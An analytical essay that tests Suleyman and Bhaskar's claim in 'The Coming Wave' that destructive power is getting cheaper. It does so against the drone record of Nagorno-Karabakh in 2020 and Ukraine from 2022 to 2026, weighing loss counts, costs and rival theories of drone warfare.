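# Cheap drones in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine as evidence that offensive power is getting cheaper

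## Suleyman's argument and the Russian column outside Kyiv in 2022

Cheap armed drones are small or simple unmanned aircraft that can find a target and strike it for a fraction of what a fighter jet or a cruise missile costs. CSIS's *Introduction: How to Think About Modern Warfare* traces the idea back to the Kettering Bug, an American flying bomb from the end of the First World War. Large-scale use came with the war between Azerbaijan and Armenia in 2020 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Some writers on technology cite those wars to argue that the power to destroy is getting cheaper, that governments are losing control of it, and that artificial intelligence (AI) will push the process further.

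Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar make a widely read version of that argument in *The Coming Wave* (2023). Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft AI, and Bhaskar is a writer and publisher. They claim that almost every basic invention, from the plough to the telephone, "gets cheaper and easier to use" and then spreads everywhere, and they call this a "seemingly immutable law". The main exception they allow is nuclear weapons. They credit deliberate policy for this, helped by the fact that such weapons are very complex and expensive to make. Their argument therefore depends heavily on price, because if the next dangerous technologies are cheap, the limits that worked on nuclear weapons will not work on them.

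Suleyman's argument is about AI and synthetic biology, the design of new organisms. He thinks four features will make these technologies hard to contain, meaning hard to monitor, limit or shut down. They improve very fast, have a great many uses, act with growing autonomy, and are asymmetric, by which he means that they let a small actor do great harm to a large one. Drones are his main illustration of asymmetry.

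In chapter 7, on the four features, Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that new technology creates weak points in powers that seem dominant, so a challenger no longer has to meet "mass with mass". They quote the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin on how many people can now get lethal technology, and note that the United States and Israel have fired $3 million missiles at cheap drones. In chapter 10, "Fragility Amplifiers", they turn to the effects on the state. They argue that the coming technologies will "democratize access to power", that attacking will take less money and fewer lives than ever, and that deterrence will weaken because nobody can be sure who struck.

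The examples in chapter 10 fit its thesis poorly, because they show states reaching further than before and are weaker evidence that anyone else can. The chapter opens with WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware attack that paralysed British hospitals, then turns to the killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh with a remote-controlled gun. survival8's *Fragility Amplifiers (Ch10)* (2026), a summary of the chapter, describes the killing as a preview of things to come. According to Suleyman, the WannaCry attackers worked for a nuclear-armed state and used a tool from the US National Security Agency. Iran blamed the Fakhrizadeh killing on Israel.

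### Four claims

It helps to take the argument apart, because its pieces need different evidence.

1. Strikes have become cheaper. A given amount of damage at a given distance costs less than it did.
2. Cheaper strikes favour the attacker over the defender.
3. Power passes from states to small groups, since a small group can now afford what only an army could afford before.
4. AI will do the same thing on a larger scale.

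None of these claims follows from the one before it. Strikes can get cheaper without favouring the attacker if stopping them gets cheaper at the same pace. An advantage for attackers need not help small groups, since a government can buy the same weapons by the million. And AI might spread quite differently from drones, which are built from motors and batteries.

Suleyman writes that the technology strengthens nation-states and militias alike, and in chapter 11 he expects "immense centralizing and decentralizing riptides at the same time". He may well be right, but this makes the claim about small groups hard to test, because almost any outcome would fit it.

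The claim about AI is now common in business writing. In *The age of AI asymmetry*, a newsletter for company bosses, VandeHei (2026), chief executive of the news outlet Axios, argues that drones have proved on the battlefield that the small can destroy the big, and that AI "is proving it everywhere else". He asks readers whether they are the $3 million missile or the $35,000 drone.

### What counts as a cheap drone

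The phrase "cheap drones" covers machines that have little in common except that no pilot is on board. The Bayraktar TB2 is a Turkish armed drone the size of a light aircraft that fires guided munitions and returns to base. A loitering munition circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into the target and explodes. An FPV (first-person view) drone is smaller and cruder. It usually carries an explosive, and its pilot steers it through its onboard camera, usually straight into the target. One-way attack drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed fly to a distant target and explode there. Interceptor drones are built to destroy other drones in the air.

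The camera quadcopter, a four-rotor drone that weighs a few pounds, is at the bottom of the range. A speaker in a Carnegie Endowment discussion estimated that anybody could buy one online for "probably a couple hundred bucks". Soldiers use quadcopters to see over the next hill or to carry a grenade. Most depend on radio or satellite navigation signals, which makes them vulnerable to electronic warfare that jams or fakes those signals.

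VandeHei puts the price of the drones that Iran and Ukraine mass-produce at $20,000 to $50,000 each, at least a hundred times the price of the hobby quadcopter. Both are cheap next to a $3 million missile. But a private person can buy the quadcopter, whereas a $35,000 weapon that gets through only when hundreds fly at once requires a factory and a war budget. Because Iran and Ukraine are states, evidence about their drones supports the claim that strikes have become cheaper but has very little to do with the claim about small groups.

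### Who is the attacker?

Whether cheap strikes favour the attacker is a new form of an old question in political science. The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully, compared with defending, given the weapons of the day. Robert Jervis gave two ways to measure it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The first is to ask whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. The second is to ask whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack.

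The dollar measure is close to what drone analysts call the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what the attacker spends on a strike with what the defender spends to stop it or loses to it. Suleyman's argument about the $3 million missile is of this kind. The measure about land can lead to a different conclusion about the same war. A country under invasion can fly cheap drones too, and it is the invader who has to leave cover, drive on roads in daylight and bring up fuel and food in view of those drones.

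When Suleyman writes of attackers, he mostly means a weak party hurting a strong one. In his main drone story, about the Russian column outside Kyiv in 2022, the weak party was Ukraine, which was defending. The story is therefore a good example of his asymmetry, but it counts against any advantage for the attacker in Jervis's sense.

### Other writers and the book's reviewers

Suleyman's battlefield example is Ukraine. Other writers have made the same argument from Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in 2020 with the help of Turkish and Israeli drones. One is the economics blogger Noah Smith, in *The future of war is bizarre and terrifying* (Noahpinion, around May 2021). He had predicted in 2014 that drones would displace the infantryman as the gun once displaced the mounted archer, and he wrote that he "watched my vision come true" in the Caucasus. He expected drones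 to drive heavy weapons off the battlefield unless electronic countermeasures or directed-energy weapons became very good, very fast.

Smith's comparison with the gun weakens part of the argument. The gun did make killing easier, since a farmer with two weeks' training could shoot a nobleman who had trained all his life. But by Smith's own account, success in war then came to depend on motivating large groups of people with guns. That gives an advantage to whoever can raise a large army, which small groups can seldom do.

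The publisher's blurb for John Antal's book on the war, *7 Seconds to Die*, goes further than Smith and calls the conflict the first in history "won primarily by unmanned systems". *Death From Above*, the Washington Free Beacon's review of the journalist Seth Frantzman's *Drone Wars*, discusses Azerbaijan's drones alongside those of Hamas and describes them as a hidden advantage "for conventional armies and insurgents alike", which makes two of the four claims at once.

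Specialists have been warier. DAIO's *Beware the Hype*, a comparative study of Ukraine, Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, warns that people who search recent wars for lessons tend to overhype single elements. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that the number of drones in Ukraine encourages Western strategists to study the present at the expense of the longer historical record, in which people matter more than machines. By contrast, Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, published by the US Army War College, argues that cheap drones have changed how armies concentrate force, since large numbers of precise, expendable weapons can do what massed troops used to do. He also expects production to speed up. His argument is good support for the claim about cost, but he sets it apart from the offence-defence debate, so it does not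 settle whether attackers or defenders benefit.

The military reviewers of *The Coming Wave* are divided in a similar way. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), a cognitive scientist at a US Army laboratory and an Army colonel who works on the ethics and law of combat, accept the containment problem in their review for *Joint Force Quarterly* but think Suleyman is too attached to the nation-state as its solution. They reason that if almost anyone can eventually use Chinese or American advances, no one state can expect to contain them, so containment has to be international. Captain Worley, in a review for the US Air Force's Air University, finds the threat overstated and faults Suleyman for passing over the gradual adaptation that might lead to a less dire outcome. None of the three examines the drone story, the part of the book that officers are best placed to check.

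### The ambush

Suleyman and Bhaskar tell the story at the start of chapter 7. A Russian column of trucks, tanks and heavy artillery about forty kilometres long set off for Kyiv at the start of the invasion, and the city seemed days or hours from falling. That evening about thirty Ukrainian soldiers with night-vision goggles rode quad bikes through the forest to the head of the column, where they used improvised drones carrying small explosives to knock out a handful of leading vehicles. The wrecks blocked the road and the fields were too muddy to cross, so the column stopped. The same team then blew up a supply base. They write that "from here the Battle of Kyiv turned" and that the Russian force went back to Belarus in disarray. The unit was Aerorozvidka, which Suleyman describes as a volunteer group of drone hobbyists, software engineers, management consultants and soldiers who crowdfunded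 much of their equipment.

The details come from Julian Borger's report in the *Guardian* of 28 March 2022. His main source was Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar, one of the unit's commanders. US defence officials had also said that Ukrainian attacks helped to halt the column around Ivankiv. But the claim that thirty people stopped the offensive rests on Honchar's account of his own unit's success, given during the war, when the unit depended on donations.

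Suleyman's version also differs from Borger's report. Borger gave the column's length as forty miles, about 64 kilometres, which matches the satellite images that Maxar released at the end of February. Suleyman gives it as forty kilometres, probably because somebody swapped the unit. That error makes the feat seem smaller, but it matters much less than the other changes. Honchar described attacks over several nights, while Suleyman describes an ambush on a single evening. The thirty people in Borger's report were special forces soldiers and drone operators, and they carried sniper rifles and remotely detonated mines as well as drones. Some of the drones had thermal cameras, and some could drop 1.5-kilogram bombs. Honchar credited the whole team, not just the drones, with destroying two or three vehicles at the head of the column on the first night. Suleyman leaves out the rifles and mines,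 which makes the raid look like the work of drones alone.

Aerorozvidka's members were also experienced. The group formed in 2014 and had been flying drones over the war in eastern Ukraine for most of the eight years since.

### What stopped the column

The most detailed early study of the battle is *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, published in November 2022 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Its lead author, Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, is a Ukrainian lieutenant general. His co-authors are Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, who study land warfare at RUSI, and Oleksandr Danylyuk, a Ukrainian security specialist. A general may have his own reasons to credit the regular army over volunteers, so the report is not a neutral source either. But it draws on Ukrainian General Staff records of a whole campaign, whereas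 the *Guardian* relied on one officer's recollection.

Zabrodskyi and his co-authors conclude that Ukraine blunted the attack on Kyiv mainly with the massed fire of two artillery brigades, not with shoulder-fired anti-tank missiles, as is popularly believed. Their argument against crediting the missiles applies even more strongly to a few drones carrying 1.5-kilogram bombs.

They also find much of the explanation on the Russian side. Moscow planned to overrun Ukraine in ten days. Its deception gave it an advantage of about twelve soldiers to one north of Kyiv, but the secrecy this required meant that fighting units got their orders only hours before they crossed the border. They were not ready for a serious fight, and their commanders had no second plan if a quick advance failed. On the first day, paratroopers landed at Hostomel airport, just outside the capital, but could not secure it for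 the transport aircraft that were to follow. The quick advance had failed, and the invasion now depended on the roads.

Mud kept heavy vehicles on paved roads, as Suleyman himself says, and Ukrainian forces blew up bridges and flooded the valley of the Irpin river, which lay between the Russians and Kyiv. On 3 March the British Ministry of Defence reported that the column had made little discernible progress in three days, and blamed Ukrainian resistance, mechanical breakdown and congestion. American officials reported shortages of fuel and food. According to *Army Aviation Colonel Vasyl Mulik*, an interview with a Ukrainian army pilot, helicopters from the Brody brigade also hit Russian columns along the Zhytomyr highway in the first days of the invasion, and the brigade lost a crew on 28 February.

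The dates don't fit well with the idea that the ambush turned the battle, because the Russians fought on for three or four weeks after it. By 10 March, satellite images showed that much of the column had dispersed into nearby woods and villages. The Russians kept attacking at Irpin and the village of Moshchun for most of the month, and left the region only around the start of April.

The method also predates drones. In the winter of 1939–40, Finnish ski troops used rifles, mines and felled trees to stop Soviet columns on forest roads and then cut them into pieces. A long column on a single road is vulnerable no matter what weapon hits its first vehicles. Drones let a few people make that attack at night and from a safer distance, which is a useful advantage but far from a revolutionary one.

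Zabrodskyi and his co-authors estimate that Ukraine lost about 90% of the drones it used between February and July 2022, and that only around a third of drone missions succeeded. A *Washington Post* column, *The Ukraine war is revolutionizing military technology. Whoever masters it wins* (2023), cites RUSI's estimate that a quadcopter lasted three flights on average and a fixed-wing drone six. The columnist adds that both sides could tolerate such losses because the drones cost so little. This is fair evidence that strikes and reconnaissance had become cheaper.

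Aerorozvidka can probably claim a few vehicles, a delay of some days on one of the main roads to Kyiv, and perhaps a supply depot, for which Honchar's word is the chief evidence. Its reconnaissance may have been more valuable. The unit told the *Guardian* that on the first day of the war its drones found about two hundred Russian paratroopers hiding at the edge of Hostomel airfield and helped Ukrainian forces shell them. This fits the RUSI account much better than the ambush does. Zabrodskyi and his co-authors call drones essential at every level of an army, mainly because they let commanders and gunners see the battlefield. Cheap drones made the state's expensive artillery more accurate. Without the two artillery brigades, thirty people on quad bikes could have held up the head of the column for a few nights, but they probably could not have kept it out of Kyiv.

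## Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and the record of the TB2

Nagorno-Karabakh is a better test than Kyiv of whether cheap strikes favour the attacker, because the side with the drones was the one attacking. It took mountainous ground from an army that had held it for a quarter of a century.

Nagorno-Karabakh lies inside Azerbaijan's internationally recognised borders, but most of its people were Armenian, and Armenian forces had controlled it since a war that ended in 1994. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020. Its first ground assaults failed, but its troops then broke through on the lower ground in the south, spent several weeks securing about 70 kilometres of it, and turned north towards the road to Armenia and the hill town of Shusha, which fell in early November. Moscow brokered a truce that ended the war on 10 November, after 44 days. According to CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*,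 the truce brought in some 2,000 Russian peacekeepers, and Armenia lost a good deal of territory. Azerbaijan acknowledged at least 2,900 dead, and Armenia almost 4,000 dead and missing.

### How Azerbaijan used its drones

Most of Azerbaijan's drones were foreign. It had an unknown number of TB2s, about 35 Israeli surveillance drones and some 240 Israeli loitering munitions, 50 of them Harops. These figures come from Calcara, Gilli and colleagues' *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), the main academic case against drone enthusiasts.

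Azerbaijan had to destroy the Armenian air defences first, and it used decoys to find them. It had converted about sixty Antonov An-2s, Soviet biplanes best known as crop dusters, to fly by remote control. *What the United States Military Can Learn from the Nagorno-Karabakh War* (Thomas, Jamison and colleagues, 2021) describes how the biplanes flew low over the front and into range of the Armenian missiles. A missile crew has to switch on its radar to shoot, which reveals the radar's position. When the crews engaged the biplanes, TB2s and loitering munitions flying higher up attacked the crews. Calcara and colleagues add that Turkish jammers blinded many of the radars that still worked.

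The TB2s could loiter in fair safety because Armenia's older air defences either could not reach them or could not detect them, according to the Israeli military historian Hecht (2022) in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*. A TB2 could fire from up to eight kilometres away, beyond the range at which Armenia's short-range Osa and Strela-10 missiles could hit so small an aircraft. Armenia's longer-range Soviet systems were designed for bigger, faster targets and could not detect the drones. Only the Tor, a newer Russian system, was a real threat, and Armenia apparently had six. Azerbaijani operators watched one Tor from a safe distance until its crew folded the antenna and drove it into a garage, then hit it with several loitering munitions.

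With the air defences thinned out, surveillance drones and TB2s could search behind the Armenian front day and night. Unarmed drones could send coordinates to the artillery, which Thomas and colleagues estimate could then fire to within about ten metres of the target. Special forces who had slipped through the lines marked other targets with lasers. In Hecht's sample of strikes recorded in photographs and video, 38% of the targets were artillery, 28% were trucks, and 22% were tanks and other armoured vehicles. The drones were therefore used mostly behind the front, against the guns, reserves and supplies that the Armenian infantry depended on.

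### Counting the losses

The standard count of equipment losses comes from Oryx, a group of open-source analysts who identify wrecked or captured equipment from photographs and videos and record what destroyed each item where the images make that clear. Oryx (2020) lists 1,676 Armenian items, including 844 wrecked and 796 captured, against 243 Azerbaijani items. Oryx warns that the true losses were higher. The Dupuy Institute's *Losses in latest Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (2020) advised "considerable caution" about an early version of the count because its compilers were far away, watching drone footage.

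Oryx lists 255 Armenian tanks as lost. TB2s destroyed about 85 of them, loitering munitions 13 and Spike anti-tank missiles 23. About as many were destroyed by unknown causes as by Spikes. Drones thus account for about two-thirds of the tanks destroyed, but less than two-fifths of the tanks lost, because Azerbaijani troops captured 103. Drones account for a larger share of the air-defence missile systems destroyed, about 30 of the 34 that Oryx lists. TB2s hit most of the short-range launchers, and loitering munitions hit the Tors and the long-range S-300s.

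Over the whole list, Mitzer and Oliemans, who run Oryx, credit TB2s with 567 ground targets and loitering munitions with 74, together about three-quarters of everything destroyed. That share is probably too high. Drones film their own strikes, so a truck hit by a TB2 is likely to end up on the list, while one hit by an artillery shell ten kilometres behind the front may never be photographed. The Azerbaijani defence ministry also chose which videos to publish, and it published only hits.

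Hecht tries to correct for this by comparing the images with the total that President Ilham Aliyev claimed after the war. He finds 563 certain kills by drones, almost 45% of Aliyev's figure. His number is lower than Oryx's mainly because, according to his notes, it leaves out about 85 jeeps and vans. The drones' true share may be higher than 45%, since some of their kills may never have been published and Aliyev had good reason to inflate his total. A reasonable guess is that drones destroyed between half and three-quarters of the equipment that Armenia lost to enemy fire.

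### Antal's case that drones won the war

That is a very large share for a type of weapon that Armenia barely had. John Antal, a retired US Army colonel, builds the strongest case on it in his book *7 Seconds to Die* and in an article for European Security & Defence (2021). He finds Azerbaijan's victory unsurprising, given its money and its Turkish ally, but the way it won exceptional. Mountains normally favour the defender, but Azerbaijan used thermal cameras to find traditionally camouflaged Armenian positions, and drones or drone-guided artillery settled most engagements before the two armies came within range of each other, so Armenian troops could neither hide nor shoot back. Azerbaijan put the videos online, and Antal thinks they helped break Armenia's will to go on.

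The opening strikes are his best evidence. Militaire Spectator's review of the book reports that drones destroyed half of Armenia's air defences and 40% of its artillery in the first fifteen to twenty minutes. A former commander of the Armenian forces in Karabakh gave the same percentages for the first morning, according to The National's *Azerbaijan fixes up captured Armenian tanks from Nagorno-Karabakh war*. He had no wish to flatter Azerbaijan, but he did have a motive to blame his defeat on equipment. The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the failure of Azerbaijan's ground attacks for days afterwards. Either the losses were smaller, or losses on that scale were not enough to let ground forces break through.

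Antal is less careful with his other numbers. He writes that videos confirm drone strikes on as many as 185 Armenian tanks, but Oryx's later list has only 146 tanks destroyed by weapons of every kind. The Dupuy Institute's copy of the Oryx count from 2 November 2020 stood at 177 tanks, so he probably took a running total of Armenian tank losses from every cause and attributed them all to drones. His descriptions of Armenia also conflict. The article describes it as outnumbered and outspent, but a passage from the book in Isegoria's *The Armenians basked in the glories of their past victories* (2024) calls it "a near equally matched foe". The difference matters because the more evenly matched the armies were, the more of the result has to be credited to drones.

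### The hider-finder theory

Calcara and colleagues think the enthusiasts are focusing on the wrong thing. They build on the political scientist Stephen Biddle's argument that armies since the First World War have survived modern firepower by using cover, spreading out, suppressing enemy fire and combining different arms, and that skill at this explains who wins. They argue that air warfare changed in a similar way from the 1960s, when radar and guided missiles became so good that either side could usually destroy whatever it could find. Since then, each side has had to find the other without revealing itself, which is hard for both because aircraft have nothing to shelter behind and radar has to transmit to detect anything.

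On this view, a drone is one more aircraft in a contest between hiders and finders. Whether it gets through depends on how well its side can jam, deceive and scout compared with how well the other side can detect it and shoot it down. If drones had fundamentally changed this contest, they should get past working air defences, help the weaker side, and make close combat unnecessary. Calcara and colleagues checked these predictions against Libya in 2019–20, the Syrian civil war and Nagorno-Karabakh, the wars that drone enthusiasts cite most.

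In Libya, Turkey gave twelve TB2s to the government in Tripoli in mid-2019. The government's rival, General Khalifa Haftar, had Russian short-range air defences supplied by the United Arab Emirates, and his forces destroyed nearly all of the drones within months. The government's drones became useful again only after November 2019, when Turkey sent missile batteries and its KORAL jamming system. By mid-2020 the government had lost 22 of its 24 drones. In the Syrian province of Idlib, early in 2020, Turkish forces found Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, jammed Syrian radars and struck the soldiers with drones. The Syrians then gave up their phones, sent orders on paper and brought in Russian short-range systems, which shot down ten Turkish drones in a few days.

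The TB2 had done badly elsewhere in the eighteen months before its success over Karabakh in autumn 2020, which is hard to explain if the drone itself decides the result. Calcara and colleagues attribute the success to Armenian weaknesses. Most of Armenia's missiles dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and no network connected them, so a radar that detected a drone often could not pass the target to a launcher that could reach it. Commanders put their air defences too far forward, in fixed positions. Troops drove in columns in daylight and kept bunching together for days after the strikes began. Late in the war, better Russian equipment reduced the drones' advantage somewhat. The Polye-21 jamming system disrupted Azerbaijani drones for four days, and Buk and Tor missiles shot some down, but there was too little of this equipment and it arrived too late.

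Their best example is the battle for Shusha. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines and climbed cliffs to reach the town. Fog kept the drones out of the fight, so the roughly 2,000 Armenians defending the town could use their tanks. The attackers won in the streets with rocket-propelled grenades, portable missiles and artillery support. Armenia accepted terms soon afterwards.

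### How the two sides answer each other

Antal could accept all of this about Shusha, since he says himself that aircraft cannot take and hold ground. He would reply that 400 lightly armed men could take a town from 2,000 defenders only because six weeks of strikes had already ruined the army behind those defenders. Hecht, whose figures support parts of both cases, thinks that Azerbaijan could not have succeeded as it did without drones, but that they came nowhere near winning the war alone. His figure of 563 kills comes to about thirteen a day, and Azerbaijan's advance was not easy, since it lost at least 2,900 soldiers.

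The sharpest disagreement is about concealment. Calcara and colleagues believe that dispersal and camouflage would have spared Armenia many of its losses. Hecht, who otherwise shares their scepticism, doubts this because most of the terrain had no tall vegetation, the drones' cameras found vehicles under nets and in small woods, and an army that stays hidden cannot bring up reserves or counter-attack. If he is right, hiding on the ground has become harder than the theory allows, and the only real remedy is to shoot the drones down. His evidence is incomplete, though, because the videos leave out any vehicles that the drones never detected.

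They also disagree about modern air defences. Mitzer and Oliemans write that the Tor and the Russian jammers were "entirely incapable" of hindering the drones, while Calcara and colleagues think the equipment worked once it arrived. Six Tors in a mountainous war zone provide too little evidence to settle the question.

One comparison supports Antal. Azerbaijan had used Israeli loitering munitions against Armenia since 2016, and after a four-day clash in July 2020 an Armenian general boasted that his army had shot down more than a dozen drones. Two months later the same army was helpless, and Hecht notes that the only drone Azerbaijan had added was the TB2. This suggests the TB2 itself made a considerable difference. But Turkish help increased at about the same time, and a border clash strains an air defence much less than a full invasion does.

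Calcara and colleagues also make their task somewhat easier by testing whether drones cause a revolution on their own, which Antal does not claim. Their finding that drones help the stronger side has a weakness too. The Tripoli government was the weaker side in Libya until Turkey intervened, and after that it counts as the stronger one. If foreign backing is part of strength, a weak actor that wins with foreign drones can never be evidence against the finding.

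The remaining lesson, about control of the air, is an old one. Hecht quotes Rommel's complaint that troops under an enemy-controlled sky fight at a hopeless disadvantage, and he judges that Azerbaijan's drones achieved no more than well-run air forces with pilots had achieved in earlier wars. Azerbaijan was unusual in doing this without such an air force.

### Whether this was cheap power

Azerbaijan, which won the war, was far richer than Armenia thanks to oil and gas, so this was not a case of a poor country winning with a cheap weapon. Thomas and colleagues put Azerbaijan's military spending from 2006 to 2019 at nearly $29 billion, against roughly $6 billion for Armenia, or almost five to one. Antal puts the ratio at six to one. Calcara and colleagues, using data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, report that each country spent around $150 million in 2000, but that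 by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion and Armenia $638 million. The ratios differ with the years chosen. *Azerbaijan's Victory* (Anglim 2021) puts Azerbaijan's annual military budget at "just $2 billion", which is small by American or British standards but roughly consistent with a total of $29 billion over fourteen years.

The price of a TB2 depends on what it includes. Antal gives about $3.5 million for the aircraft and $70,000 for a Harop. A TB2 also needs a ground control station, data links, guided munitions, an airfield and a trained crew. Plakoudas and Sofitis record in their study of the drone's career that Romania signed a $321 million contract in 2023 for eighteen TB2s with ground stations, training and support, which comes to nearly $18 million per aircraft. That is still cheap beside a modern fighter jet, but about five times the figure people usually quote.

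A complete TB2 system was only part of what Azerbaijan used. Azerbaijan had opened an air base just for drones near Baku in the mid-2010s and had been building Israeli-designed drones under a joint venture agreed in 2009. Plakoudas and Sofitis note that Israel supplied nearly 70% of Azerbaijan's arms imports over about five years. Turkey provided jammers, target-finding aircraft and skilled personnel. Thomas and colleagues doubt that Azerbaijani crews could have mastered the TB2 in the few months they had it, and suspect that Turks carried out much of the campaign. Calcara and colleagues cite reports that Turkish commanders oversaw it, including one in *Storm over the Caucasus*, a study of the war published in Moscow by the defence think tank CAST (2021).

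Armenia's behaviour suggests that effective drones were not both cheap and easy to get, because we would expect a losing army to rush to buy them if they were. Armenia had a few small reconnaissance drones and a loitering munition of its own, and as defeat approached it fired ballistic missiles instead.

Hecht makes the best argument on the other side. He writes that drones are a useful improvement for the United States or Israel, which already have strong air forces, but were a huge leap for a state like Azerbaijan, whose air force was small and weak. He calls this a strategic revolution, though he sees no tactical one. This seems right, and it supports Suleyman's claim that strikes have become cheaper. It supports his claim about small groups much less, because only a government with oil revenue and two generous suppliers could pay the bill.

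### The TB2 in Ukraine

The TB2 remained effective against Armenia. According to Oryx (2022), TB2s destroyed two more S-300 batteries when fighting broke out again on the border in September 2022. By then, the TB2 had nearly disappeared from the fighting in Ukraine.

Ukraine had bought TB2s before the Russian invasion, and for the first few weeks they seemed to repeat their success in Karabakh, as many people had expected. Russian columns were advancing hastily without properly organised air cover, and TB2s destroyed supply vehicles and missile launchers. In May 2022 they attacked Russian vessels near Snake Island in the Black Sea. Then the front settled, and Russia set up its air defences and jammers in depth. Plakoudas and Sofitis cite a RUSI estimate of up to ten electronic warfare systems for every 20 kilometres of front. The TB2, which flies slowly at medium altitude, could not survive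 long against these defences. Ukraine kept some for reconnaissance, and there were reports of new strikes in the late summer of 2023, but the aircraft never regained its early role.

This is close to what the hider-finder theory would predict. In their article, finished as the invasion began, Calcara and colleagues warned that drones alone would not make up for Ukraine's weaker conventional forces.

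Plakoudas and Sofitis point out that 2022, when the TB2 disappointed in Ukraine, was also the best year for sales that its manufacturer, Baykar, had ever had. In December Albania became the drone's 27th operator. Good marketing and Turkish diplomacy explain part of this, but many of the buyers were probably also making a sensible choice. An African government fighting rebels who have no radar or long-range missiles can expect results similar to Azerbaijan's in 2020, and will never face the defences Russia had in 2022. In such a war the TB2 strengthens the state against the rebels.

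The results of 2020 therefore apply to wars in which one side can afford aircraft like the TB2 and the other cannot shoot them down. They provide little evidence about a war between two armies with working air defences, or about the FPV drones that Ukraine and Russia took up in large numbers from 2023. Calcara and colleagues studied only drones of more than 600 kilograms, and an FPV drone weighs a few kilograms.

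## Ukraine from 2023 to 2026: cheap drones in attack and defence

Both armies in Ukraine now fly FPV drones in huge numbers, so neither has the advantage in drones that Azerbaijan had in 2020. This makes Ukraine the best test so far of whether cheap strikes favour the attacker.

### How much of the fighting drones do

Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones of all kinds in 2024, according to *Game of drones* (October 2025), a study by the Polish state think tank OSW. OSW expected more than 4.5 million in 2025, including over 2 million FPVs. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister in 2019–20, gives a reported total of 4 million for 2025. The evidence for 2026 is weaker. *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026), a Ukrainian news digest from h.ua, reports that the state procurement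 agency ordered 300% more drones than in 2025. That would be four times as many, but the figure counts orders rather than deliveries.

Most estimates of casualties from drones come from the Ukrainian side. OSW, relying on a *New York Times* report of March 2025, attributes 70–80% of Russian killed and wounded to drones. Zagorodnyuk writes that drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's forces and inflict over 80% of enemy casualties. The Ukrainian defence ministry counts 302,000 Russian casualties from drones between January and 25 October 2026. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) breaks this total down by month. Units upload a video of each strike to DELTA, a battlefield data system that Aerorozvidka first developed, and specialists at Brave1, a government technology programme, check the videos. Few wartime counts have a better method,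 but the specialists work for the Ukrainian side.

The ministry's count supports a lower share than 80%. At the pace of its first 25 days, October would have ended with about 34,500 drone casualties. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* gives the Ukrainian General Staff's estimate of Russians killed and wounded from all causes that month, and reports that October's total, the previous record, was lower. Ukraine's figures therefore imply that drones caused at least half of October's losses. The true share may well be higher, since some strikes probably go unfilmed and the General Staff may overestimate total losses. Ukraine's separate drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, reported hitting more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026), but many other drone crews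 serve in ordinary brigades.

Drone hits have grown much faster than drone casualties. Ministry figures in Averre's *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (2026) show about 105,800 hits in January and 257,264 in October. Casualties rose by only about 17% over the same months, again based on October's early pace. Most of the extra hits must therefore have been on targets other than soldiers, and many were probably on other drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026), counted 408,000 Russian drones hit by late October. Averre also points out that a hit does not always destroy its target.

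Estimates of vehicle losses to drones vary so much that they can't be measuring the same thing. Davis repeats a report that FPVs cause half of all losses of the T-90, one of Russia's newest tanks. OSW, citing a French general, says drones destroy nearly 85% of targets of every kind at the front. Mandle (2025), in *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems*, reports that FPVs destroy only 10–15% of vehicles, and that most FPV strikes come after a mine or missile has already immobilised the vehicle. Any count based on the final strike credits those losses to the drone.

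Hit rates have a similar problem. OSW reports that the accuracy of Ukrainian drones rose from 30% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, but also that 60–80% of FPV strikes still fail to destroy their targets, largely because of armour and electronic warfare. It also cites an estimate that jamming stopped up to 75% of all drones on both sides in 2024. The 70% accuracy figure presumably leaves out most of the drones lost to jamming. A newer rate is hard to calculate because the ministry's figure of 1.8 million completed drone missions in September 2026 does not separate strikes from other flights.

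### The kill zone

The "kill zone" is soldiers' name for the strip of ground that drones constantly watch and strike. Ukrainian sources quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) put its depth at 500 metres to two kilometres in 2024 and at ten kilometres or more by the summer of 2025. One soldier told the institute, an American think tank, that any vehicle within five kilometres of the front was "good as finished". Near Dobropillia, troops were carrying supplies up to 14 kilometres on foot.

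The zone depends on observation as much as on explosives. Reconnaissance drones, ground sensors and soldiers' reports feed a shared digital map, and Zagorodnyuk writes that the time between seeing a target and striking it has shrunk to minutes and sometimes seconds. A force has to gather before it can attack, and if it gathers inside the zone, the other side sees it and strikes before the two forces meet.

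Davis uses two models to explain why this changes the value of numbers. Frederick Lanchester, writing around the First World War, modelled forces that fire continuously at each other. Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it, so fighting strength grows with the square of numbers. A force twice as large is four times as strong, which is a good reason to concentrate forces. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, later modelled missiles that arrive in salvos. In a simple version of his equations, the losses from one salvo equal the number of weapons that get past the target's defences divided by the number of hits needed to disable one unit.

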